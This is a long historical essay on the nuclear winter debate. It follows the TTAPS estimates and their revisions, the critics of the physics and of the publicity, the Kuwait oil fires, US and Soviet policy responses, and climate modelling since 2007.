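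Schneider had given a temperature estimate that February, in a talk at NASA's Ames Research Center, where three of the TTAPS authors worked. The account comes from *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz 1986), a Wall Street Journal article by Russell Seitz, a critic of the nuclear winter theory who was then a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs. According to Seitz, Schneider said that after a severe 6,500-megaton war, July temperatures in the middle of the United States might be somewhat above 50 °F (10 °C). July there normally averages about 25 °C, so this is a drop of up to 15 °C.

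Seitz concluded that the depths of nuclear winter were now hard to tell from the coolest days of summer. But American farmers use 10 °C as the temperature below which maize effectively stops growing, so a July only a little warmer than that could ruin the harvest. Thompson told CBS in December 1986 that nothing in the simulations made him think human extinction was a real possibility. Martin notes, however, that Thompson and Schneider resisted the reading that they had rejected the basic idea. MacCracken said in a Retro Report documentary that his global models never gave anything like Sagan's result, but that even a nuclear autumn would have huge effects on the environment and on farming. In the same film, the physicist Frank von Hippel said he thought much of the public had concluded that the danger was exaggerated and that they need not worry.

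The TTAPS group published a reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*, in *Science* in January 1990. The group now estimated that the most likely quantity of soot from a full-scale war in midsummer would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C, and by up to 35 °C in some places. It also gave more weight to other dangers, including the failure of monsoon rains and severe damage to the ozone layer.

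| Study | Smoke | Season | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 225 Tg | Average over the year | Inland average falls to −23 °C, a drop of about 35 °C |
| Covey and colleagues, 1984 | Absorption optical depth of 3, fixed in place | Any | Continental interiors can fall well below freezing within days |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 180 Tg | Average over the year | Daylight below a tenth of normal for about two weeks; no temperature endorsed |
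| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Various amounts | January and July | Significant cooling; smoke lasts longer in July |
| Schneider, 1986, according to Seitz | A 6,500-megaton war | July | Central United States somewhat above 10 °C, up to 15 °C below normal |
| TTAPS, 1990 | Most likely amount from a full-scale war | Midsummer | Average drop of 10 to 20 °C in northern mid-latitudes, up to 35 °C locally |

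These results cover different regions and seasons, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, Sagan and his colleagues cut their estimate by between 40 and 70 per cent in seven years. Sagan had warned his readers in 1983 that winds might reduce the cooling by 30 per cent, but the revision was larger. The difference matters most around freezing point. A drop of 15 degrees from an average July temperature of 20 or 25 °C would be disastrous for farming, but the average would stay above freezing, unlike in the Arctic darkness described in the Parade article.

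Most of this revision came from better treatment of the atmosphere, which the TTAPS team knew best. The quantity of smoke, which they had largely borrowed or guessed, stayed nearly as uncertain as before. In *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), the Livermore physicist Joyce Penner surveyed the published figures and found that they allowed either comparatively minor effects on the climate or massive ones. Researchers could not burn a city to measure its smoke, but they tried to get better data from a forest fire. Late in 1986 a team from the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke, according to a newspaper column on Science Musings (1986).

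### Objections to the physics

Some of the critics' objections concerned the calculation and would have applied had Sagan never gone near a television studio.

Edward Teller's main objection was that smoke was unlikely to stay in the lower atmosphere for weeks or months, because atmospheric water rains out and evaporates again about once a week. The smoke in the TTAPS baseline weighed about 10,000 times less than that water, according to Reason. Teller had a good case for smoke that remains in the lower atmosphere, and in the later models rain did remove much of it. The reply was that sunlight lifts part of the smoke above the rain. TTAPS had only sketched this effect, but Malone's group could calculate it.

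Reason added that the world already produces about as much smoke every year as TTAPS expected from a war, without disaster. This argument is weaker, because ordinary smoke enters the air gradually and soon leaves it. If it lasts a week, emissions of 225 Tg a year keep only about 4 Tg in the air at any time. The magazine had a stronger argument about firestorms. It reported that smoke from the wartime firestorms in Hamburg and Dresden rose no higher than 10 kilometres, while TTAPS had modelled some plumes reaching 19. The National Research Council's committee addressed this by putting all its smoke below 9 kilometres, and still found severe darkness.

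S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, attacked the theory several times. In a later article for the Independent Institute, he objected that it worked only if the smoke was thick enough but not too thick, spread around the globe and stayed up for months. The saturation effect weakens his objection about thickness, since any amount of smoke from about 50 Tg upwards gives similar darkness at first. His doubts about coverage and duration were reasonable, and the three-dimensional models changed the estimates of both. Singer also argued that nuclear explosions would inject water vapour into the stratosphere and form thin, high clouds, which would initially warm the ground and cause a "nuclear summer". The main climate models of the period did not show one.

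John Maddox, the editor of Nature, wrote a series of cautionary comments. One, headlined "Nuclear winter not yet established", appeared in the same issue as the paper by Covey and colleagues. The headline accurately described the science in March 1984. Other critics pointed out that big volcanic eruptions had thrown up huge quantities of dust without freezing the world. The TTAPS side answered that volcanic dust absorbs far less sunlight than the same mass of soot.

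Russell Seitz mocked the model Earth in TTAPS as a "bone-dry billiard ball", with no continents or nights and permanent sunlight at one-third strength. He also compared the theory to 40 coin tosses that must all come up heads. The first criticism was fair, and TTAPS had acknowledged its main points. The second was wrong because most of the quantities in the calculation, unlike coin tosses, vary along a scale, and a lower value for one can offset a higher value for another. The committee had used middling values throughout, so its estimate did not depend on every value being unfavorable.

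Martin thinks the two sides were partly answering different questions. Sagan and Ehrlich wanted decision-makers to know that the worst cases were possible. Their critics wanted to know the most likely outcome, and put the burden of proof on the people giving the warning. Even perfect data would therefore have left some of the disagreement unresolved. Martin also found that many of the participants had taken similar positions before. Ehrlich had been warning of environmental collapse for years, and Maddox had been attacking such warnings for about as long.

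### Objections to the publicity

The harshest criticism was of the researchers' conduct. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in Nature in January 1986 that research on nuclear winter had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Seitz's article attributed the sentence to Nature itself, but he later credited Emanuel by name, in a text that appears in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). George Rathjens, also of MIT, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Rathjens chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for arms control, so nobody could easily dismiss him as a defender of the arms race.

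Seitz said that the organisers had paid a public relations firm an $80,000 retainer before the scientific review meeting of April 1983, and that Sagan refused to release the meeting's transcript. Sagan had then asked the participants for comments and published about two dozen favourable ones. According to Seitz, Sagan had also quoted the companion paper by Ehrlich and colleagues in Foreign Affairs as saying that an extinction as bad as the dinosaurs' was likely in almost any realistic war between the superpowers, but the sentence did not appear in the published paper. Seitz also complained that TTAPS had left 136 pages of supporting data out of Science and referred readers to a paper "in preparation" that was still unpublished three years later.

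The missing data and the missing quotation are the most serious of these charges. Without the data, outsiders could not check the most important assumptions. The quotation apparently came from a draft, so the review process had rightly removed an extreme claim, but it still reached policy readers.

Turco and his colleagues answered in letters to the Wall Street Journal and to The National Interest, which had run a longer version of Seitz's article. They defended the peer review of their work and pointed to later studies that supported it. Turco also described Seitz as a stock investment consultant "now dabbling in atmospheric physics" who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin checked this description and found it inaccurate. Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard and had published peer-reviewed research, and his previous job had been director of technology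 assessment at an investment firm. It was also odd for Turco to criticize Seitz for working outside his field, since Turco's own team had just moved into fire science and targeting.

Seitz had supported his case with scathing remarks attributed to famous physicists, so Martin wrote to them. Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Richard Feynman couldn't remember whether he had said that the scientists didn't know what they were talking about. Freeman Dyson did not believe he had ever called the study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", but could not prove it. Victor Weisskopf did not recall saying that the science was terrible, though he might have called it unreliable, and he still thought it was. The TTAPS scientists had told the newspaper that Weisskopf "forcefully" denied the quotation, but his reply to Martin was much less firm.

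The most complicated case was a Soviet scientist's supposed remark that the Americans were playing with toys. Seitz had heard about it from Kosta Tsipis of MIT. Tsipis explained in a memo that the Soviet scientist had been discussing the one-dimensional model. Tsipis thought Seitz had misapplied the remark to three-dimensional models. Tsipis and Sagan agreed that newspaper readers would not follow the distinction, so Sagan should issue a simpler denial. The published version went further, saying that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing".

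### The George C. Marshall Institute

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway put this dispute in a wider political setting in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In 1984 the physicists Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that supported President Reagan's proposed missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, was a different person from Russell Seitz, who wrote the articles against nuclear winter.

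The theory weakened the case for missile defence, because even a fraction of the warheads getting through a shield might still cause a climatic disaster. Oreskes and Conway argue that supporters of the programme responded by attacking Sagan and then science in general. According to Smithsonian magazine, the institute worked mainly by pressing news organisations to "balance" stories critical of missile defence with favourable ones. The institute and its successor later used similar tactics on climate change.

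This helps to explain why the argument became so bitter and went on so long, but not why the estimate fell. The decisive revisions came from climate modellers such as Thompson and Schneider, who used better models and said openly that the remaining danger was serious. Rathjens opposed the institute in the arms debate. Some of the hostile critics noticed real errors, even if they had political motives.

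### The Kuwait oil fires

The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 provided a rough field test of the theory. Retreating Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which burned for months and released huge amounts of black smoke.

In January 1991, Sagan debated Singer on the ABC programme Nightline. Sagan said that if Kuwait's oil wells burned, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia, and he compared the possible outcome to 1816, the "year without a summer" that followed the eruption of Mount Tambora. Singer expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres and be washed out by rain within three to five days. Turco, Crutzen and other nuclear winter researchers gave newspapers alarming forecasts, but Richard Small, who had calculated smoke quantities for nuclear war studies, predicted in Nature that the effects would be regional.

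In the spring of 1991, Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew research aircraft through the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells. They published the results in Science in 1992, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*. Over parts of the Persian Gulf the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight. But there was less smoke than expected, it was less black, and it did not last long. The plumes generally stayed below about 6 kilometres, well short of the stratosphere. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the effect on the global climate was probably insignificant.

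Singer later recalled that the smoke "rained out after a few days". He was much closer to the truth than Sagan on the main point, though the smoke rose several times higher than he had predicted. Sagan listed his own forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and the Gulf had cooled by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared.

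The fires were a fair test of Sagan's forecast about Kuwait, which proved wrong, but a much weaker test of nuclear winter. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even if that rate had held for the eight months until crews put out the last well, the total would have been less than 1 Tg. The National Research Council's baseline war produced 180 Tg of smoke within days. If only a fifth of that were soot, it would still be more than 36 times Kuwait's total. The wells also burned as hundreds of separate flames, whereas a single mass fire several kilometres across can drive a column of air upwards.

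Still, the result was some evidence against the theory. Sagan had relied on sunlight to loft the smoke, but it did not lift these plumes very high. That was a reason to be less confident that sunlight would easily loft smoke even from moderate fires. The test did not show whether a burning city could put its smoke high enough to begin with.

### The cost to Sagan

Sagan's colleagues had mixed feelings about his fame long before nuclear winter. Harvard refused him tenure in 1968, when he was already known for writing and speaking to the public. The 1983 campaign made his fame more of a problem, because people tended to identify the theory with him alone, and their opinion of him affected their opinion of it. According to the historian Lawrence Badash, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, critics faulted Sagan for "strutting around on the TV screen", an image that made many scientists uncomfortable.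 The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. joked that Sagan was so arrogant that people might have confused the two of them.

In 1992 Sagan was a candidate for the National Academy of Sciences, the most prestigious scientific society in the United States. Some members objected, and after a debate he did not win enough votes. Opponents argued that his research was not good enough. Supporters pointed to his many scientific papers and suspected envy. One supporter, the biologist Lynn Margulis, who was a member of the academy and Sagan's former wife, blamed jealousy. His biographers Keay Davidson and William Poundstone both give weight to colleagues' resentment of his celebrity.

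Nobody knows how many votes Sagan lost over nuclear winter when the academy rejected him as a member. The vote came a year after the Kuwait forecast failed, which probably hurt him, but members may also have objected to his two decades of popular books and television. The scientific establishment did not reject him entirely. The American Physical Society had already given the TTAPS team, along with Crutzen and Birks, its Leo Szilard Award for physics in the public interest, and in 1994 the academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for bringing science to the public.

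Sagan's co-authors had published the same estimates, and there is little sign that this damaged their careers. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986 and later became the founding director of an environmental institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pollack remained a leading planetary scientist at NASA Ames until his death in 1994. Ackerman became a professor and directed a climate research institute at the University of Washington. Toon became a professor at the University of Colorado and kept working on nuclear winter. Crutzen, who had started the research on nuclear winter with Birks, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ozone.

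## What nuclear winter changed in Washington and Moscow

Both superpowers soon took notice of nuclear winter. Congress held hearings, the Pentagon paid for research, and Soviet scientists raised the subject at conferences from Helsinki to Washington. The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) says that Sagan's prediction influenced politicians. Both governments clearly studied and quoted the warning, but it is much harder to show that either made a different decision because of it, such as building fewer weapons or aiming them differently.

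### Hearings and research in Washington

According to Scouras and colleagues, Congress held its first hearings on the subject in September 1982, in response to Crutzen and Birks's paper on smoke and more than a year before Sagan's article in Parade. Sagan testified several times in 1984 and 1985, as did other nuclear winter researchers and some of their critics. Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet modeller, also appeared before a subcommittee.

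Government weapons scientists also started early. In August 1983 a team at Livermore, including MacCracken and Penner, finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of a National Security Archive text, the team calculated that smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the land there by 5 to 10 °C on average, and continental interiors by up to 30 °C. The team stressed the uncertainties but reported "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Teller, who had founded the laboratory, was surprised by the TTAPS findings and looked for ways to refute them, but he too wrote that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter.

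Government funding for nuclear winter research grew from a very low base. The Defense Department spent $400,000 in fiscal year 1983 and planned to spend $2.5 million in 1986, and the Department of Energy added about $2 million a year. Total government spending was about $3.5 million in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986. Some scientists thought this was too little to get results in a reasonable time.

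### The Weinberger report

In the defence authorisation for 1985, Congress ordered the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, to review the science of nuclear winter and evaluate what it implied for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence. He had to explain how he would act on that evaluation.

In a 17-page reply, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that smoke and dust from a major nuclear war could cool the ground, and NBC reported that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. But Weinberger also wrote that nobody could yet predict the size of the effect, even roughly. His most striking evidence was a new wildfire study by Small and Bush, who estimated, month by month, how much vegetation would burn around 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. They got less smoke than TTAPS had assumed for such fires, by a factor of more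 than 30 in July and almost 300 in January.

This was a serious discrepancy, but it concerned only wildfires. In the TTAPS baseline, cities and suburbs supplied about 137 of the 225 Tg of smoke. By the optical-depth formula, that smoke alone would let through only about 7 per cent of direct sunlight.

Weinberger concluded that deterrence, arms control and Reagan's missile defence programme all remained "fundamentally sound". He wrote that the United States did not aim at populations, and that over about 20 years it had cut its stock of weapons by some 30 per cent and their total explosive power almost fourfold. He expected newer, more accurate weapons to continue that trend. He thought that even a single layer of missile defence might protect the atmosphere better than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. The agency responsible for civil defence saw no point in changing its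 plans until the science improved.

The point about populations is weaker than it looks, because Weinberger also wrote that American forces had to threaten the Soviet leadership's military, political and economic assets, many of which were in cities. A bomb aimed at a ministry or a factory would set fire to the surrounding district, whatever the planner intended. The argument for missile defence compared arms cuts, which the Soviets might refuse, with a shield that nobody had built.

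Congress was dissatisfied and ordered another report by March 1986. That month the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, published its own review, *Uncertainties Surround the Long-Term Effects of Nuclear War* (1986). The auditors had interviewed many officials in the Pentagon and the armed services. All knew about nuclear winter, but none planned to do anything about it. An official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told them that nobody had issued new guidance. When planners assessed the consequences of using nuclear weapons, they still counted only immediate blast damage.

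War planning offers the clearest evidence on American decisions, because a change would have shown up there first. If planners had taken the climate into account, they would have needed an estimate of fire and smoke for each target. The White House science office told the auditors that basic research had to come before policy, and one of its officials thought policy assessments were four to six years away. The office also complained that the auditors gave the theory too much validity by discussing its policy implications at all.

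The US government continued to study nuclear winter. In September 1985 the Pentagon received a report on how it could affect strategy, including the choice of targets, though the Los Angeles Times noted in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* that the report did not represent official policy. A 1988 study by several agencies projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution, according to the National Security Archive.

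### Hawks and doves

Politicians used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. Representative Timothy Wirth, a Democrat from Colorado, told NBC in March 1985 that the country should build fewer weapons. Reagan had discussed the subject a few weeks earlier, on 11 February. In footage used by Retro Report, he said that many reputable scientists thought no one would win a nuclear war, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". But in an interview that day, published by the Reagan Library (1985), he also said that the United States was militarily weaker than the Soviet Union and had been "kind of unilaterally disarming". He then used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence.

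Sagan drew the opposite conclusion. In March 1985 he clashed with Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, over the Weinberger report. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan called missile defence a "Maginot Line in the sky", after the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. He proposed that American and Soviet scientists study nuclear winter together. Perle refused because, he said, Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Congress later passed a non-binding provision urging the president to propose such a study to the Soviets.

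The General Accounting Office collected the policy lessons people were drawing and could set a contrary one beside most of them:

- Deep cuts might prevent a nuclear winter, or they might make a nuclear war look safer to fight.
- Fear of the climate might deter a nuclear attack, or it might make a conventional war more likely.
- The theory might slow the arms race, or it might start a new one, in small weapons that burrow into the ground and light fewer fires.

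This was possible because the scientists had raised estimates of the harm a nuclear war would do, while the politicians were arguing about what made one likely. People who believed that large arsenals lead to war now had more reason to cut them, and those who believed that strength prevents war had more reason to stay strong. The science did bear directly on some choices, such as how many warheads to aim at targets in cities, but on those the Pentagon said it needed more research.

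### The Soviet model

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, were the first to simulate a nuclear winter in three dimensions. Aleksandrov was a mathematician whose superiors had moved him into climate research in 1976. On visits to the United States he learned to use American climate models and obtained copies. For nuclear winter he adapted a model from 1971. It had two layers, reaching up to about 12 kilometres, and boxes measuring 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, or roughly 1,300 kilometres by 1,700 at the equator. Simulating one year took 40 hours on the centre's BESM-6, and Aleksandrov estimated that an American Cray-1 would have needed about eight minutes.

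The model had the merit of including winds, and it let the temperature of the sea change, which the first American simulations did not. But Leon Goure, who studied the Soviet work under contract to the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for nuclear weapons effects, found a basic error. His *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) explained that TTAPS had given an optical depth for all the light that smoke and dust would absorb or scatter. The Soviet modellers read the figure as absorption alone and so made the cloud about three times too absorbent. They also chose a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the TTAPS baseline. MacCracken calculated that their assumptions amounted to about 1,000 Tg of smoke, more than four times the TTAPS figure. Their model cooled the United States by about 40 °C.

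Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the mistake in 1985, lowering the optical depth from 7 to 2.2. This raised the share of direct sunlight getting through from less than 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent. They published the milder results twice in English, but other Soviet writers kept using the old ones.

Sagan had thanked Soviet colleagues in Foreign Affairs for organising "independent confirmation" of a climatic catastrophe. But the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment released in 2010, concluded that the Soviet work came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models, and called it replication rather than verification. The assessment acknowledged that a few Western scientists considered the work original and independent.

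The CIA was right about the smoke, because two groups that start with the same guess about how much smoke a war would produce don't confirm the guess by agreeing. The judgement on the atmosphere seems too harsh, since a model with winds and oceans tested something that the single column of TTAPS could not. The CIA and Goure's sponsors had a stake in belittling Soviet science, but Stenchikov's own correction supports them on the main error. Some Soviet scientists also had doubts. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that small changes in a model's inputs could greatly change its results, and Kirill Kondratyev thought that Aleksandrov had gone far beyond what his limited work could support.

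### How Moscow used the idea

Soviet scientists expressed no such doubts in public. Aleksandrov told a Soviet press agency in April 1984 that a nuclear war of any size would either end the human race or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". Nikita Moiseyev, a senior figure at the Computing Centre, said that 100 to 150 megatons on major cities would end life on Earth. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists admitted in private that substantial uncertainties remained.

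The CIA concluded that Soviet officials used nuclear winter mainly as propaganda. They hoped to persuade scientists abroad, who would then persuade Western voters and governments that the American arsenal was too large. Goure (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, reached the same conclusion from published Soviet sources. Soviet broadcasters and newspapers also used the theory to argue against Reagan's missile defence, saying that any shield would let some missiles through.

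Soviet citizens heard much less about nuclear winter than audiences abroad did. When scientists met in Leningrad in May 1984 to discuss the effects of nuclear war, the news agency TASS covered the meeting in detail in English, but Pravda and Izvestiya did not mention it. Goure suggests that the authorities feared causing panic and "morally disarming" their own people. The campaign abroad lost its best-connected spokesman when Aleksandrov disappeared in March 1985. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, Soviet publicity about nuclear war emphasized radiation instead of cold.

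The CIA did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Yevgeniy Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the research, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the General Staff. The analysts expected no change in Soviet weapons policy as a result, partly because Moscow saw no change in Washington's. They suggested watching for a large increase in food stockpiles, which might show that the leadership had begun to take nuclear winter seriously. Planners worried mainly about fallout would prepare for about 30 days of survival, and those worried about failed harvests for about a year. By mid-1986 Goure had found no sign of any effect on civil defence or on military strategy.

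### The allegation that the KGB invented it

Soviet propagandists used nuclear winter so eagerly that some people have concluded they invented it. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service repeated this claim in *The Kremlin's pipe dream*, published in 2025. Without citing a source, the service states that the KGB started the debate with a disinformation campaign to stop the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe, and that Western scientists probably spread the idea without knowing where it came from.

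The documented history contradicts this. Sagan's group came to the subject from studying dust on Mars, and Crutzen and Birks came to it from ozone. Soviet research began only in 1983, according to the CIA, and probably got its basic data from the review meeting that Sagan's group held in Massachusetts that April. The CIA's analysts, who were looking for Soviet manipulation and had questioned a Soviet scientist who defected, found that Moscow was exploiting an American theory. Even Weinberger, who complained at length about Soviet propaganda, traced the concern about smoke to Crutzen and Birks. Livermore's weapons scientists also got a similar answer, and it is hard to see how the KGB could have arranged that.

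The service also gets the timing of the protests wrong when it says that the theory created fertile ground for the demonstrations against the Pershing missiles. Knoblauch notes that Europeans were already protesting by September 1983, and Sagan's article in Parade did not appear until the end of October. The KGB could still have secretly helped to spread the idea later, which would fit the open campaign that the CIA described.

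The Estonian service also alleges that the Kremlin planned to revive the theme in 2025 to frighten Americans out of helping Ukraine. The alleged plan involved the veteran broadcaster Vladimir Pozner, televised dialogues like those of the 1980s, YouTube, podcasts and, ideally, influential American science communicators. The service offers no evidence that outsiders can check, but the allegation could be true even though the story that the KGB invented nuclear winter is almost certainly false. Propagandists can use sound findings as readily as bad ones, so their interest in nuclear winter is not evidence of how cold it would get.

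### Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group

Some Soviet citizens used nuclear winter to challenge their own government, as the historian Paul Rubinson described in a 2014 article, which Knoblauch reviewed. One of them, Vladimir Brodsky, belonged to the Moscow Trust Group, an unofficial peace group whose members presented nuclear winter as a danger more important than ideology. Sagan could take that message to Congress, but when Brodsky campaigned on the street, the authorities watched him, tried him for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him.

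Rubinson argues that the Soviet government's refusal to tell the public about nuclear winter strengthened a belief that it cared nothing for its people. The theory became a symbol of free speech for the dissidents. This fits well with what Goure found in the Soviet press. Their agreement makes the account somewhat more credible, because Goure, a Pentagon contractor, and Rubinson, a historian of antinuclear protest, had little reason to give the same one.

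It is less clear what the dissidents achieved. Knoblauch says their efforts had some effect, citing the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. But that prize went to a joint Soviet-American organisation while Brodsky was still in prison, so it is poor evidence of his influence. Rubinson does show that the Soviet authorities could not control an argument once they had endorsed it.

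### Did nuclear winter help to end the arms race?

The best evidence that the nuclear winter warnings had an effect comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991. In a 2000 interview for Salon, he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth. Knowing this, he said, was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality, to act".

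Gorbachev made the decisions, so his testimony is important evidence. But he was speaking more than a decade after the main events, and he did not name any decision he would otherwise have made differently. He also had other reasons for alarm at the time. In a televised address in May 1986, he said the Chernobyl accident showed what an abyss would open if nuclear war came. He may well have learned about nuclear winter from Velikhov, who became one of his advisers, but this connection shows only that he could have known about it.

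Another way to look for an effect is to compare the treaties with what the two sides had proposed before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had proposed in 1981 to eliminate the longer-range ones. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, close to the 5,000 Reagan had proposed in 1982. Its overall limit was 6,000 warheads each under the treaty's counting rules, or 12,000 together, which is six times the top of Sagan's range for the climatic threshold. The negotiators were therefore probably not trying to make a nuclear winter impossible.

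The American arsenal had also been shrinking for years before 1983, as Weinberger's figures show. In 1986 the General Accounting Office found little evidence that nuclear winter had helped bring the two sides back to negotiations. It therefore seems likely that American policy would have been almost the same without the warnings.

The Soviet side is harder to judge. The important change was that Gorbachev accepted terms that earlier leaders had refused. The CIA's assessment can't explain why he did, because it dates from before he took power, and neither can Goure's evidence, which ends in mid-1986, more than a year before the first treaty.

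Historians disagree less than they seem to about whether nuclear winter influenced policy. Lawrence Badash concluded that it was plausible but did little to shape policy. He drew heavily on events in Washington, where the record supports his conclusion. Rubinson agrees that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter, but he thinks that some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. He counts it among the causes that helped to end the Cold War, along with human rights and *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" of a significant effect on arms reductions. Rubinson's modest claim is compatible with that finding, because nuclear winter could have strengthened a leader's resolve without visibly changing the terms of a treaty.

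Archives could narrow the question of how much nuclear winter changed policy. The most useful find would be a Soviet document from 1985 to 1987, such as Politburo minutes or instructions to negotiators, in which a senior official cited the climatic effects of nuclear war to argue for a concession that Moscow had until then rejected. Velikhov's briefing papers would show what the leaders were told, and civil defence records would show whether anyone stored more food. If the Soviet military studied the climatic effects of its own war plans, its reaction to the results would matter more than anything Soviet scientists said at conferences. The Reagan Library lists White House files on nuclear winter. Drafts of American arms control proposals from before and after 1983 would show whether the theory ever changed the numbers proposed or only what officials said in speeches.

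### Why officials lost interest

By the early 1990s official interest in nuclear winter had largely died out, although researchers had not disproved the theory. In explaining the decline, Scouras and colleagues give the most weight to the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem very unlikely. Their own count of publications suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The number of new papers peaked soon after TTAPS and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The end of the Cold War better explains why interest did not recover in the 1990s than why it fell.

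Their other explanations fit the earlier decline better. Nobody could agree on what to do about nuclear winter, and most officials thought the proposals that would have removed the threat, such as near-total disarmament, were impractical or dangerous. The estimates became milder but remained very uncertain, which made the theory easy to set aside. Many officials also associated it with Sagan's politics. Scouras and colleagues call the science "inconvenient" and think some people questioned its credibility because they disliked the policies that came with it.

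Deterrence gives a nuclear power another reason to stay silent about nuclear winter. If a government says publicly that using its weapons would ruin the climate for everyone, including its own citizens, an enemy may conclude that it would never use them. Scouras and colleagues suggest that this may be why the United States does not publicise the risk, even though fear of nuclear winter might also make an enemy more cautious.

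Officials stayed quiet about nuclear winter when the danger of nuclear war seemed to grow again, with new arsenals in South Asia and North Korea and a large build-up in China. Congress did not return to the subject until the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which ordered a new study of the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. Unredacted's *Documents from the Origin of Nuclear Winter Theory* (2022) said it was unclear whether the government was doing any other work on the question.

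## Nuclear winter research since 2007

In 2007 several of the original researchers returned to nuclear winter, including Brian Toon and Richard Turco of TTAPS and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had built the Soviet model with Aleksandrov. Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University, led much of the new work. The superpowers had cut their arsenals deeply since the 1980s, but India and Pakistan had become nuclear powers, so the group began by studying the effects of a much smaller war.

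Toon and his colleagues imagined India and Pakistan each exploding 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) describes how they estimated the soot from population density and the amount of burnable material per person, taking figures from rich countries and halving them for South Asia. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and later studies assumed that rain would wash out a fifth of the soot early on. The total came to about 5 Tg. Like most recent researchers, they counted only black carbon, the part of smoke that absorbs sunlight strongly, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the smoke totals of the 1980s.

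Robock and his colleagues put this soot into a climate model for *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007). In the model, the Earth's average surface temperature was about 1.25 °C below normal for several years and still about 0.5 °C below normal a decade later. The bombs had less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals.

The cold lasted so long because sunlight heated the soot and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it took years to come down. The model's atmosphere reached 80 kilometres, and the simulation covered ten years instead of a few weeks. An anonymous referee wrote in an *Interactive comment* (2007) that the lofting of the soot "completely governs the result".

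The same group then simulated a war between the United States and Russia. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model* (2007), 150 Tg of soot cooled the globe by 7 to 8 °C for years, and by 4 °C after a decade. The world was about 5 °C colder than today at the depth of the last ice age. A run with 50 Tg produced roughly half as much cooling. These are averages over land and sea, so they look milder than the inland temperatures in TTAPS. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) repeated the 150 Tg case with a more detailed model. The soot left the air sooner, but the cooling was at least as severe at first, with summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

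India and Pakistan were meanwhile building more and larger nuclear weapons. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a war in which the two countries used 250 nuclear weapons against cities could release 16 to 36 Tg of soot and cool the world by 2 to 5 °C. They estimated that the attacks would immediately kill 50 to 125 million people.

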